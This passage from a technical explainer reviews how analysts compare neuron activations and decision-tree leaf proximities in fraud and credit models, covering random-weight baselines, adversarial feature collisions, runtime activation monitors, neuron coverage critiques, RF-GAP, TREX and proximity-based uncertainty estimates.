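Some overlap arises by chance. If two customers' top three neurons were picked at random from a layer of n neurons, they would share 9/n on average. For a layer of six, this is 1.5, so the two shared neurons in the example are only slightly more than chance would produce. For a layer of 100, the average is 0.09, so two shared neurons would be far more than expected by chance. Neurons that are active for nearly every customer also raise the overlap between pairs, including pairs with nothing relevant in common.

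Similar records also produce similar activations in a network that has learned nothing. If a record changes by δ, a neuron's weighted total changes by w · δ, and ReLU never enlarges a difference. Therefore:

|σ(w · (x + δ) + b) − σ(w · x + b)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖δ‖

Here ‖w‖ and ‖δ‖ are the lengths of the two vectors. For the earlier fraud neuron, one extra payment changes the activation by at most 0.5. The inequality holds for any weights, trained or random, and similar bounds hold for later layers.

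An analyst can calculate the expected overlap for a network with random weights. Suppose the weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on zero, and the biases are zero. The probability that a first-layer neuron is on for one of two records and off for the other is then θ/π, where θ is the angle between the records in radians. Records 18 degrees apart will differ in 10 percent of the neurons on average, and records at right angles will differ in half. An untrained layer therefore shows the contrast that Hall and colleagues look for, at least when the groups differ in their raw data. To find out what training added, an analyst can give the same network random weights and repeat the measurement.

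The last layers of a trained classifier need a different baseline because records with different scores must have different activations there. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) describes a network's prediction as the output of a linear classifier applied to its final activations. A clear gap between fraudsters and good customers in that layer therefore mostly shows that the model is accurate, which the analyst could measure more directly by counting errors.

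A comparison is more informative when it distinguishes the actual outcome from the model's score. For example, the analyst could compare fraudsters whom the model detected with those it missed. If the missed fraudsters activate the same neurons as good customers, the model's scores for them are consistent with its internal activations but still wrong.

### Unlike images with nearly identical activations

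Even a large overlap doesn't guarantee that two inputs are alike. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took a source image and an unrelated "guide" image, then looked for a slightly altered copy of the source with the guide's activations. If φ<sub>k</sub>(I) is the list of activations that image I produces in layer k, the search is:

minimize ‖φ<sub>k</sub>(I) − φ<sub>k</sub>(I<sub>guide</sub>)‖² while every pixel of I stays within δ of I<sub>source</sub>

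In the experiments, δ is usually 10 on a colour scale that runs to 255, so people can hardly see the changes. In one example, a picture of a car produces almost the same activation pattern as a picture of a dog.

They ran the search on more than 20,000 pairs of images, targeting the last hidden layer of the image classifier CaffeNet. The altered copy often became the guide's nearest neighbour in that layer. Only 8 percent of the copies stayed as close to their source as two images of the source's class are on average. In a separate test of 100 random pairs, the network gave the copy the guide's label in 95 cases and never gave it the source's label.

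Sabour and colleagues also measured how much the active neurons overlapped between each source and its altered copy. They divided the number of neurons active for both images by the number active for either. By this measure, the two good customers above would have an overlap of 3/4. The overlap was 78 percent in the first convolutional layer, 60 percent in the third, 33 percent in the fifth and 12 percent in the last hidden layer, so two pictures that look the same to a person can have very few active neurons in common. Ordinary adversarial examples, which are altered only to change the label, overlapped more with their sources, at 39 percent in the last hidden layer.

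To see whether training caused this, Sabour and colleagues repeated the search on versions of CaffeNet with random weights. In the trained network, with δ at 10, the altered copy's distance from the guide in the last hidden layer was 12 percent of the original distance between source and guide. The figure was also 12 percent with random weight vectors at right angles to one another, and 26 percent with ordinary random weights. Sabour and colleagues suggest that the network's structure may be partly responsible.

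This is compatible with the inequality above, because the inequality depends on the total length of the change. An image for CaffeNet has 154,587 numbers, so changing each by 10 can move the image by 10 × √154,587, or about 3,900. A continuous function can change a great deal over that distance. But the experiment was a search for exceptions and didn't measure how often a random network gives ordinary look-alike images the same active neurons, so it can't provide the random-weights baseline for maximum activation analysis. An analyst still has to compute that baseline for the model in question.

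The search often failed on a network further trained on a narrow set of pictures, and on handwritten digits and low-resolution images unless the changes became visible. A customer record with thirty fields has far fewer inputs across which small changes can add up, so the result may carry over only weakly to banking. The task is even easier when one image does not have to stay close to its source. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* reports that it is straightforward to construct pairs of images with drastically different content and nearly identical activations.

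Sabour and colleagues compared the altered copies' activations with those of natural images near the guide and found nothing that marked the copies as unusual. This is the most troubling detail for Hall and colleagues' argument. If someone could construct a fraudulent record in this way, an analyst who inspected the active neurons would see a typical good customer.

### Warning about unfamiliar patterns

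An analyst can also compare activations while a model is in use, to find inputs that it handles unlike anything in its training data. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, proposed an early monitor of this kind, with automated driving in mind. It works as follows:

1. After training, run the training images through the network again and keep those that it classifies correctly.
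2. For each class, store the activation patterns that these images produce in one layer near the output.
3. Add every pattern within a chosen Hamming distance γ of a stored one. The enlarged set is the "comfort zone" for that class.
4. In use, compare each new input's pattern with the comfort zone for the class that the network has chosen, and issue a warning if the pattern is not there.

Suppose the monitor for good customers has stored the patterns 110100 and 110110. A new customer with the pattern 111100 triggers a warning at γ = 0 but not at γ = 1, because the pattern differs from 110100 in only one neuron. Raising γ from 0 to 1 enlarges the comfort zone from 2 to 12 of the 64 possible patterns. The monitor warns constantly if γ is too small and never warns if γ is too large.

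Real layers have too many possible patterns to list, so the researchers store the sets as binary decision diagrams, a compact format that makes lookups fast. The format becomes impractical beyond about 200 neurons, so for larger layers they monitor only the neurons that most affect the class score, which they identify from the gradient of the score with respect to each neuron's activation.

The monitor was tested on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using a layer of 40 neurons. The network misclassified 1.19 percent of the validation images. The first two columns of results below come from the paper, and the last two are derived from them.

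| Distance γ | Images that triggered a warning | Warnings that coincided with an error | Share of all errors caught | Error rate among images without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% | 0.40% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% | 0.77% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% | 1.01% |

At γ = 0, for example, 0.82 percent of all images (7.66 percent × 10.70 percent) were both misclassified and flagged. The overall error rate was 1.19 percent, so 69 percent of the misclassified images were flagged (0.82 / 1.19).

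These results partly support the argument from activations. Forty neurons allow about a trillion patterns, but 92 percent of the new images produced exactly the same pattern as some correctly classified training image of the class the network chose. The network was therefore highly consistent. Images without a matching pattern were also about 27 times as likely to be misclassified as images with one.

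But even at the strictest setting, 31 percent of the errors had a pattern that the monitor had stored from correct decisions. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka highlight γ = 2, where the monitor rarely gives a warning and nearly a third of its warnings are correct. At that setting it misses 84 percent of the errors, and the network is only slightly less likely to err on an image without a warning than on an average image. The researchers also used validation images to choose γ, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

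The second test used German traffic signs and a monitor for the stop sign alone. At γ = 0, 33 percent of images triggered a warning, and 10 percent of the warnings coincided with errors. At γ = 3, these figures were 4.6 and 55 percent. The network's error rate of 3.27 percent covers all the signs, so the share of stop-sign errors the monitor caught can't be calculated from these numbers.

A warning from the monitor guarantees that no correctly classified training image of that class produced a pattern within distance γ. The researchers argue that this guarantee makes the monitor easier to certify than a statistical detector. However, it covers only the novelty of the pattern, so the network's answer may still be right when there is a warning or wrong when there is none.

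A bank could use the network's own output probability as a simpler warning sign, but this probability can be high even for inputs unlike the training data. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) gave a network trained on digits 10,000 pictures of clothing, and it assigned about 4,000 of them to some digit with a probability of at least 0.95. A simple correction, dividing the class scores by 3 before converting them to probabilities, made it possible to filter out many of the clothing pictures. The 2018 experiments did not compare the pattern monitor with output probabilities, so they don't show how much the monitor adds.

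### Later monitors

On-off patterns ignore how strongly a neuron responds. Box monitors address this by recording each neuron's lowest and highest activation on the training data and warning when a new activation falls outside that range. In the six-neuron example, neuron 2's activation ranged from 0.4 to 1.5 for the good customers. A new customer with an activation of 5 could still have a familiar on-off pattern, but the box monitor would give a warning.

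A box sets a range for each neuron separately, so it can include combinations of activations that never occurred in training. If two neurons always rise and fall together, the box still accepts an input for which one is high and the other low. In *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021) study a remedy, which is to group the training activations into clusters and draw a smaller box around each. In their example with five points, the two small boxes together have an eighth of the area of the single large one.

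Wu and colleagues also build boxes from the network's incorrect decisions. Their monitor accepts an input whose activations fall only in boxes from correct decisions, marks it as uncertain if they also fall in boxes from incorrect ones, and otherwise rejects it. This addresses a weakness of the argument from activations by checking whether a familiar pattern has led to mistakes before. If the two kinds of box still overlap after the analyst shrinks them, the network does not separate its right and wrong decisions well in that layer. The method can use only known mistakes, so a bank would need confirmed cases of missed fraud.

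Small changes in the input can also trigger false warnings. In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng (2020) tested monitors on a laboratory race track, where a network used camera images to plot a vehicle's path. Slight differences in conditions such as lighting could produce unfamiliar activation patterns when nothing was wrong. Cheng considered a false alarm rate of around 1 percent too high for automated driving.

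Cheng's solution uses an idea from sensitivity analysis. For each training image, the method calculates a range that is certain to contain each neuron's activation under every perturbation up to a chosen size. The monitor stores a 1 if the neuron is on throughout its range and a 0 if it is off throughout. Otherwise, it accepts both values. This cut false alarms from 0.62 to 0.125 percent of cases, while the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. However, the monitor can never warn about an input within the chosen distance of a training image, even if the small change makes the network's answer wrong.

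Recent work simplifies these monitors further and extends them to other data. *RangeAD* (2026) is especially relevant to banks because its main experiments use tabular data. It takes a classifier trained on clean data and gives each neuron an interval based on quantiles of its training activations, so that a few extreme training records can't widen the interval. It then checks new records against these intervals, using activations the network already computes. *TERMon* (2026), a monitor built into hardware, replaces checks on individual neurons with eight summary numbers, each with its own trusted range. Monitoring then takes fewer resources, but it is further from the original aim of seeing which neurons respond to which inputs.

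Despite better engineering, how to evaluate monitors remains unsettled. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan note that the field lacks a rigorous approach to designing and validating them, and they call their own demonstration a bad example because clothing was the only unfamiliar input it used. Clothing is easy to tell from digits, but a bank would care more about a new type of fraud that closely resembles ordinary spending. A monitor's results on clothing would be weak evidence of how well it could detect such fraud.

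### Judging a test set by the neurons it activates

Neuron coverage uses activations to judge the test data instead of the model. Software engineers have long measured how much of a program's code their tests run, since a test can't expose a fault in code that it never reaches. In 2017, the creators of a testing system called DeepXplore applied the idea to neural networks. For a test set T, neuron coverage is:

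coverage(T) = (number of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold for at least one input in T) / (total number of neurons)

With a threshold of zero, the two good customers in the example cover four of the six neurons, or 67 percent. Adding the fraudster raises coverage to 100 percent, even though three customers are too few to test a fraud model. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) point out in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* that a few inputs are usually enough to reach high coverage in real networks too.

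Researchers have therefore proposed stricter measures. One divides each neuron's activation range into sections and counts how many the test set reaches. Another, top-k neuron coverage, counts the neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one input, so it is the measure most similar to Hall and colleagues' drawings. Surprise measures compare a test input's activations with those from the training data, and surprise coverage is how much of the range from familiar to unfamiliar inputs the test set includes.

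If these measures were good guides to testing, test sets with higher coverage would expose more faults. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked this on four image datasets and five networks. Many misclassified images fail for the same reason, so they grouped similar failures and counted each group as one fault. They then drew 60 test sets at each of several sizes and calculated the correlation between coverage and the number of faults.

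They conclude that coverage and faults are not correlated, although some of their comparisons did show statistically significant correlations. On four of the networks, neuron coverage correlated significantly with faults in 2 of 20 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about one, and top-k coverage did so in 4 of 20. On the same network and dataset, a measure based on unusually high activations had a correlation of −0.28 with test sets of 100 images and +0.27 with sets of 200. Both correlations were statistically significant despite their opposite signs, which suggests that the scattered positive results are poor grounds for relying on coverage.

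A measure called geometric diversity did better. It represents each image by a list of features and calculates the volume that these lists span, which is larger when the images differ more. Its correlations with faults on the same four networks were modest, ranging from 0.25 to 0.39, but much more consistent. The features are activations from a separate, general-purpose image network, so a tester can calculate the measure without running the model under test.

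Earlier studies often reported that coverage rose when a test set included adversarial examples. Aghababaeyan and colleagues argue that this doesn't show that coverage helps find errors on natural inputs, and they cite other studies that found no significant correlation between the two. Coverage can reasonably be defended as a measure of how thoroughly a test set exercises a network, rather than how many faults it exposes, but a bank would then need another reason to think that exercising more neurons makes its tests better.

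Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, a critique of a 2023 measure called Neural Coverage. Neural Coverage avoids thresholds by calculating how much the activations in each layer vary, both individually and together. As a result, coverage can fall when a tester adds inputs. If two inputs give a neuron activations of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs with activations of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the test set still includes the original two.

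To deal with this, Neural Coverage ignores any input that doesn't raise the score, but the result then depends on the order of the inputs. If the inputs with activations of 10 and −10 come first, the score reaches 100 and the inputs with 5 and −5 are ignored. If 5 and −5 come first, the score reaches 25 and then rises to 62.5. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times and found that the lowest score was up to 10.42 percent below the highest on the image collection ImageNet, and up to 4.22 percent below on the smaller collection CIFAR-10. The last layer also contributed more than 89 percent of the total in every case, although the score is meant to cover the whole network.

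They also tested the designers' assumption that an ordinary test set should score higher than a set of slightly perturbed images that the network still classifies as before. They created 101 deliberately faulty versions of a network using CIFAR-10 and counted how many each set exposed. The ordinary images exposed 44 and the perturbed ones 46. The difference is too small to show that the perturbed images are better, but it undermines the assumption that they must be worse. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues recommend judging coverage measures by whether they lead testers to a wide range of real or planted faults.

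## Comparing the trees that respond to similar and dissimilar inputs

Every record reaches a leaf in every decision tree, so a tree is never off for a given input the way a neuron can be. An analyst who wants to mark three trees in red, as in the drawings of neurons, needs another way to decide which trees responded most.

Hall and colleagues use a low residual for this purpose. This has some intuitive appeal, since the trees that fit a fraudster best might be the ones that have learned about fraud. But they state the rule only briefly, without a formula or an example, and it is hard to apply in practice.

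### Low residuals as activations

A neuron's activation depends only on the input, so an analyst can compute it for a new loan applicant. A residual also depends on whether the applicant defaults, which the lender may not learn for years. The rule therefore works only for past records, and even there the outcome can distort the comparison. Suppose two applicants have identical records but only one defaulted. They reach the same leaf in every tree and get the same score. In a forest whose trees vote for a class, the trees that voted "default" are active for one applicant and all the others are active for the other, so the two applicants have no active trees in common.

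Each tree in a random forest predicts the target, so its residual at least has a clear meaning. If the trees vote, a tree's residual is zero when its vote is correct. In an accurate forest, most trees vote correctly on most records, so largely the same trees are active for good customers and for fraudsters. If every tree voted correctly on every record, every tree would be active for every customer, and the contrast Hall and colleagues look for would disappear.

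The training method adds another distortion. Each tree's random sample leaves out about 37 percent of the training records, which are "out of bag" for that tree. Rhodes, Cutler and Moon (2022) explain in *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities* that classification trees typically keep splitting until each leaf holds sampled records of only one class. Such a tree classifies its own sample correctly, except for identical records with different labels. The list of active trees for a training record therefore depends mostly on which random samples included it.

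In boosting, each new tree predicts the error left by the earlier ones, so "the residual for a tree" is ambiguous. Suppose the true value is 10, the ensemble starts at 0, and each tree's full output is added:

| Tree | Output | Prediction so far | Residual after this tree | Gap between the tree's own output and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 9.5 |

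The third tree is the most active by the residual after each tree because it leaves the smallest one, although it supplied only 0.5 of the final prediction of 9.5. Comparing each tree's output with the error it was trained to predict (10, 3 and 1) gives the same residuals. Comparing each output with the true value instead makes the first tree the most active, but only the first tree was trained to predict 10.

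Training shrinks the residuals for most of the training set, so later trees, which often matter least, tend to look active for good customers and fraudsters alike. Rashmi and Gilad-Bachrach (2015) report in *DART* that trees added late in boosting tend to affect the predictions for only a few records and contribute negligibly to the rest.

An analyst could instead rank the trees by the size of their outputs, which requires no true label and puts the tree with an output of 7 first. However, early trees would then rank first for most records of every kind. Comparing the leaves that two records reach in each tree is more informative.

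### Counting shared leaves

Leo Breiman, who introduced random forests, defined the proximity of two records as the share of trees in which they reach the same leaf:

proximity(i, j) = (1/T) Σ<sub>t</sub> I(ℓ<sub>t</sub>(i) = ℓ<sub>t</sub>(j))

Here T is the number of trees, ℓ<sub>t</sub>(i) is the leaf that record i reaches in tree t, and I is 1 if the two leaves are the same and 0 otherwise. For example, three customers might reach these leaves in a forest of four trees:

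| Customer | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Tree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A and B share a leaf in the first three trees, so their proximity is 3/4. A and C share one only in tree 3, so theirs is 1/4. The leaf numbers are arbitrary, so leaf 1 is no closer to leaf 2 than to leaf 3. Proximity is the counterpart for trees of the overlap measures for neurons, and once the forest is trained, computing it requires no true label for either record.

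Aumon, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Forest Proximities via Sparse Leaf-Incidence Kernels*, explain why proximity can be more useful than comparing two records directly. The training algorithm chooses splits that help predict the target, so records that differ only in uninformative features tend to end up in the same leaves. Proximity therefore gives a partial answer to which similarities should count, but that answer comes from the model being examined, so a high proximity can't show that the model was right to treat two customers alike.

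Proximities also need a baseline, because a value that is ordinary in one model can be high in another. Luzio (2026), in *Leaf Values as Coordinates*, measured how often records shared leaves in boosted ensembles trained on home-equity credit data. The average fell from about 0.51 with trees of depth 4 to 0.35 with trees of depth 8, because deeper trees divide the data more finely.

Breiman's measure has a further problem on training data. If a tree's leaves each hold only one class, two records of different classes can't share a leaf in any tree that trained on both. Rhodes, Cutler and Moon show the effect on a dataset of 208 sonar readings. The forest's out-of-bag error was nearly 16 percent, but a map drawn from Breiman's proximities separated the two classes almost cleanly. The effect would also appear if someone shuffled the class labels at random before training, since the trees would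 still split until their leaves were pure. An analyst following Hall and colleagues' rule would nonetheless find the separation reassuring.

The out-of-bag version of proximity avoids this by using only trees that trained on neither record:

proximity<sub>OOB</sub>(i, j) = (trees that trained on neither record and put both in the same leaf) / (all trees that trained on neither record)

This discards most of the forest, since only about 13.5 percent of trees (about 68 in a forest of 500) leave out both records of a given pair. In the example, if tree 4 is the only one that trained on neither A nor B, their proximity drops from 3/4 to 0.

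### Reproducing a forest's predictions

Rhodes, Cutler and Moon argue that a proximity that reflects what a forest has learned should make it possible to recover the forest's predictions. The two earlier measures don't pass this test, so they define a third, called RF-GAP. It uses the trees that did not train on record i, and finds the training records that share i's leaf in each of them:

w<sub>ij</sub> = (1/|S<sub>i</sub>|) Σ<sub>t in S<sub>i</sub></sub> c<sub>j</sub>(t) · I(ℓ<sub>t</sub>(i) = ℓ<sub>t</sub>(j)) / M<sub>i</sub>(t)

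S<sub>i</sub> is the set of trees for which i is out of bag, c<sub>j</sub>(t) is the number of times record j appears in tree t's sample, and M<sub>i</sub>(t) is the number of sampled records in i's leaf, counting repeats. Sharing a leaf therefore counts for more when the leaf holds two training records than when it holds two hundred.

Suppose the forest predicts the loss on a loan, and A is out of bag for trees 3 and 4. In tree 3, A's leaf holds two sampled records, B with a loss of 100 dollars and C with a loss of 300, so the tree predicts 200. In tree 4, A's leaf holds only D, with a loss of 400, so the tree predicts 400. The forest's out-of-bag prediction for A is the average of 200 and 400, which is 300.

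RF-GAP gives the same result as a weighted sum. B and C each make up half of A's leaf in one of two trees, so each gets a weight of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. D makes up all of A's leaf in the other tree, so it gets a weight of 1/2. The sum is 100/4 + 300/4 + 400/2 = 300.

The match is exact because both calculations add up the same terms in a different order. The forest averages the values in each leaf and then averages the results across trees. RF-GAP first adds up each training record's share of those averages, which is the record's weight, and then multiplies it by the record's value. The weights are never negative and always add up to 1.

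For classification, the proof assumes that every leaf is pure. Suppose a customer falls in one leaf in each of three trees, and fraud makes up 51, 51 and 0 percent of those leaves. The trees vote two to one for fraud, but the RF-GAP weights give fraud only 34 percent of the total weight. An analyst who limits the depth of the trees can't assume that the two methods will agree, unless the forest averages the shares instead of counting votes.

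Rhodes, Cutler and Moon checked the result on 19 datasets. The error rates of RF-GAP and the forest matched almost perfectly, with small differences due to random tie-breaking. On a heart disease dataset, the forest was wrong in 41.7 percent of its out-of-bag predictions and 47.5 percent of its test predictions, and RF-GAP's measured error rates were the same. A forest's predictions can therefore be explained exactly even when almost half of them are wrong. The proof does not assume that the forest is accurate, so it would also hold for a forest trained on shuffled labels.

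This faithfulness is still valuable. A list of the past loans behind a prediction comes closer to Jacovi and Miller's standard for intrinsic trust than a list of active neurons does. A loan officer can read the loans and object that they come from a different kind of business. *Case-based Explainability for Random Forest* (Yampolsky, Desai and colleagues, 2024) uses RF-GAP to choose such examples, including typical members of each class, records that those examples represent poorly, and the closest record with a different label. The paper tests this on data including German credit records and 4,002 investment funds.

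Proximity can also help identify unusual records. Kuchar (2026), in *RFX-Fuse*, revives an outlier score by Breiman and Adele Cutler that is high when a record has low proximities to the rest of its class. Kuchar also uses a kind of sensitivity analysis to measure which features determine a record's leaves. The method replaces the record's value for one feature with that of another record chosen at random, then counts how often the record moves to a different leaf.

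### Kernels for boosted trees

In a boosted ensemble, sharing a leaf in an early tree usually matters more than sharing one in a late tree. Aumon and colleagues describe a version of proximity that weights each tree by its contribution to the model. If three trees have weights of 7, 2 and 0.5, two customers who share a leaf only in the first tree have a proximity of 7/9.5, or 0.74. Two who share leaves only in the second and third trees have a proximity of 2.5/9.5, or 0.26. Breiman's formula weights all trees equally, so it would reverse the ranking, giving the first pair 1/3 and the second 2/3.

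AXIL, a counterpart to RF-GAP for boosted trees, rewrites a prediction as a weighted sum of the training targets. The weights can be negative because later trees correct earlier ones, so Aumon and colleagues think they measure influence better than similarity.

Brophy and Lowd (2020), in *TREX*, take the leaf values into account. They compare three kernels, which are functions that score the similarity of two inputs by multiplying matching entries in two lists and adding the results. If v<sub>t</sub>(x) is the value of the leaf that x reaches in tree t, the kernels are:

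- LeafPath: Σ<sub>t</sub> I(ℓ<sub>t</sub>(x) = ℓ<sub>t</sub>(x′))
- TreeOutput: Σ<sub>t</sub> v<sub>t</sub>(x) · v<sub>t</sub>(x′)
- LeafOutput: Σ<sub>t</sub> I(ℓ<sub>t</sub>(x) = ℓ<sub>t</sub>(x′)) · v<sub>t</sub>(x)²

LeafPath is Breiman's proximity without the division by T. To see how the others differ, suppose the leaves in the four-tree example have the values 0.5, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2 for A; 0.5, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.1 for B; and −0.6, −0.2, −0.1 and −0.3 for C.

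| Kernel | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| LeafPath | 3 | 1 |
| TreeOutput | 0.37 | −0.41 |
| LeafOutput | 0.35 | 0.01 |

TreeOutput is negative for A and C because most of the trees move their scores in opposite directions. It can also count two customers as similar when they reach different leaves with similar values. LeafOutput excludes such cases, and the one leaf that A and C share adds little to their LeafOutput similarity because that leaf hardly affects the score. Brophy and Lowd chose LeafOutput for their main experiments.

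They then trained a simpler model on the kernel to imitate the ensemble and express each prediction as a sum of contributions from training records. This model's predictions are close to the ensemble's but, unlike RF-GAP's, do not match them exactly.

One of Brophy and Lowd's experiments is a counterexample to the argument from activations. In a dataset of personal incomes, they kept 98 of the people under 18, all aged 17, and changed the labels of 83 of them to an income above 50,000 dollars. The ensemble then wrongly predicted a high income for a 17-year-old in the test data. When Brophy and Lowd ranked the training records by their similarity to this person, the top group included 97 of those 98 people. The ensemble treated obviously similar people similarly, as Hall and colleagues recommend, and this was how the bad labels led to the wrong prediction.

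Anyone who looked at the similar records in the same list would also notice the cause, which was the teenagers with high incomes. But similarity alone is a poor way to search for bad labels. In another experiment, Brophy and Lowd flipped 40 percent of the training labels in four datasets and compared ways of choosing which records to check first. Ranking records by their weight in the imitation model worked best, while ranking them by how often they were among other records' nearest neighbours often did worse than checking at random.

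Luzio uses leaf values to explain why two applicants get different scores. The score of a boosted ensemble is the sum of its leaf values, so trees in which both applicants reach the same leaf can't contribute to the difference. In the example, A scores 0.9 and C scores −1.2. The difference of 2.1 comes from trees 1, 2 and 4, which contribute 1.1, 0.5 and 0.5. Comparing leaf values identifies the trees that treat two applicants differently, as the residual rule was meant to do, but doesn't require a true label.

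In 2,060 comparisons across five datasets, the contributions matched the difference in scores to within 6.2 × 10<sup>−15</sup>, which is rounding error. For one rejected applicant, Luzio traced a gap of 2.734 to 118 trees. Of these, 75 separated the two applicants by how much of their available revolving credit they had used, and together they accounted for 2.260 of the gap. However, the contributions don't predict what changing one of the records would do. Changing only that feature would have raised the applicant's score by 1.110, because it affects other trees too.

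### Estimating uncertainty from similar records

A forest's prediction for a new customer deserves less confidence if the forest often made mistakes on the most similar past customers. Rosaler, Vamvourellis and Desai (2023), in *Enhanced Local Explainability and Trust Scores with Random Forest Proximities*, use proximities in this way to judge how likely a forest's prediction is to be correct. The comparison then uses true outcomes again, but only for past records, where the lender already has them.

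Rhodes, Brown and Wilkinson (2025) develop the idea with RF-GAP in *Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities*. For classification, one of their trust scores is the weighted share of similar training records that the forest classified correctly when they were out of bag. With the weights from the earlier example, if the forest was right about B and D but wrong about C, A's score would be 1/4 + 1/2 = 0.75. Another score, conformity, compares a record's highest proximities to one class with its highest proximities to the others.

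To test the scores, they set aside the least trusted predictions step by step and measured the accuracy of the rest. A good score makes accuracy rise quickly, which gives a larger area under the curve. They averaged the results over 72 datasets:

| Score | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Conformity with RF-GAP | 0.965 |
| Older conformity measure | 0.964 |
| Weighted share of correct neighbours | 0.932 |
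| Gap between the two highest class probabilities | 0.929 |
| Agreement between trees | 0.730 |

Similarity between records seems to help indicate whether a prediction is correct, since both conformity measures outperformed the gap in probabilities. However, RF-GAP scored only 0.001 higher than the older measure. The share of correct neighbours is the easiest score to explain to a loan officer, but it barely improved on the class probabilities that every forest already provides.

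For numerical predictions, Rhodes, Brown and Wilkinson build an interval around the forest's prediction from the out-of-bag errors of the training records most similar to the input. The interval is therefore wider where the forest has made larger errors. On 35 datasets, their intervals averaged 1.971 on a score that rewards narrow width and accurate coverage. Intervals based on the errors of all training records averaged 1.847, and quantile regression forests, an established method, averaged 1.759.

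The score is their own, and it penalizes poor coverage only lightly. An interval that should contain the true value 95 percent of the time but does so only 85 percent of the time receives no larger penalty than an accurate interval that is 10 percent wider. A bank setting aside money for losses would probably consider the poor coverage much more serious than the extra width.

Brophy and Lowd (2022), in *Instance-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Gradient-Boosted Regression Trees*, do something similar for boosting. Their method, IBUG, counts the leaves that each training record shares with a new record and selects the records with the highest counts. It keeps the ensemble's prediction and estimates its uncertainty from the spread of the selected records' true values. They compared IBUG with three specialized methods on 22 datasets, using a standard measure of how well a predicted range of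 outcomes fits the actual outcome.

| Compared with | IBUG better | No significant difference | IBUG worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGBoost | 17 | 3 | 2 |
| PGBM | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| CatBoost with uncertainty | 9 | 5 | 8 |

IBUG therefore performs about as well as the strongest of the three. Averaging the two methods' outputs gave significantly better results than IBUG alone on 15 datasets and worse results on one. This suggests that shared leaves provide some information that the other method misses. The spread was systematically too large or too small on some datasets, so Brophy and Lowd rescaled it using separate validation data. Rescaling significantly improved IBUG's results on 13 of the 22 datasets and harmed none.

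To save time, they also tried counting shared leaves in only some of the trees. Using the first trees generally worked best, and results often stayed fairly stable until only 1 to 5 percent of the trees were left. The early trees were the most useful for finding similar customers, but the residual rule tends to rank them last.

All these estimates assume that new records resemble the training data, and checking which records share leaves does little to reveal when they don't. If a tree's highest split on payment size is at 10,000 dollars, a payment of 10 million dollars lands in the same leaf as one of 10,001, provided the two match on the tree's other splits. The RF-GAP weights for the unusual payment add up to 1, as they do for an ordinary one. If the forest was usually right about payments slightly above 10,000 dollars, the 10-million-dollar payment will get a high trust score.

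### Computing proximities for large datasets

A million records form about 500 billion pairs, so until recently the cost of comparing them all limited the use of proximities. Aumon and colleagues avoid most of this work by showing that many proximities have the same form:

P(x, x′) = Σ<sub>t</sub> q<sub>t</sub>(x) · w<sub>t</sub>(x′) · I(ℓ<sub>t</sub>(x) = ℓ<sub>t</sub>(x′))

The proximity measures differ only in the weights q and w. For Breiman's proximity, both are 1/√T. For RF-GAP, q depends on which trees were trained without the first record, and w depends on the second record's share of its leaf. Each record becomes a list with one entry per leaf in the forest, and at most T entries are nonzero. Software for sparse lists can skip every pair of records that never share a leaf and still give an exact result.

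On a million records from a particle physics dataset, the calculation took under a minute, excluding the time to train the forest, and used less than 16 gigabytes of memory. Time and memory grew almost in proportion to the number of records. The out-of-bag proximity doesn't fit the formula because its denominator depends on both records together. Aumon and colleagues provide an approximation that becomes more accurate as the forest and the dataset grow.

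Kuchar's software stores a list of the training records in each leaf, so a bank doesn't need all the pairs to check a single new customer. The software can send the customer through the trees, look up the leaves the customer reaches and count which records appear most often.

Both approaches depend on small leaves. Boosted trees are usually shallower than those in a random forest, and Brophy and Lowd found that one popular boosting library sometimes put more than half of a dataset in a single leaf. Large leaves slow the calculation, and sharing one is weak evidence that two customers are alike.

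## Measuring sensitivity with sampled perturbations

Comparing neurons or leaves requires access to a model's internal parts. Sensitivity analysis needs only the ability to run the model, so analysts can use the same procedure on a neural network, a tree ensemble or a language model. Hall and Gill ask that outputs "remain acceptable", and to make this a test that a model can fail, the analyst has to define "acceptable" in numbers:

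1. Choose the records to test, ideally a random sample of those the model will meet in use.
2. Choose the perturbation and its size, such as adding up to 50 cents to each payment.
3. Score each record before and after the change.
4. Compare the difference with a tolerance set before seeing any results.

Setting the tolerance before seeing the results keeps an analyst from choosing one because the model meets it. A stability test should also use perturbations too small to change the right answer. For example, a credit model is faulty if its score stays the same when a customer's debts triple.

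The analyst must also decide whether to measure changes in the score or in the decision. Suppose the invented fraud model flags scores above 0.5, and the tolerance is 0.05. If a customer's score moves from 0.48 to 0.51, the change is within the tolerance, but the model now flags the payment. A move from 0.10 to 0.30 exceeds the tolerance, but the model passes the payment both times. Averages can also hide large changes. If one score in a thousand jumps from 0 to 1 and the others don't move, the average change is only 0.001.

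### Changing one variable at a time

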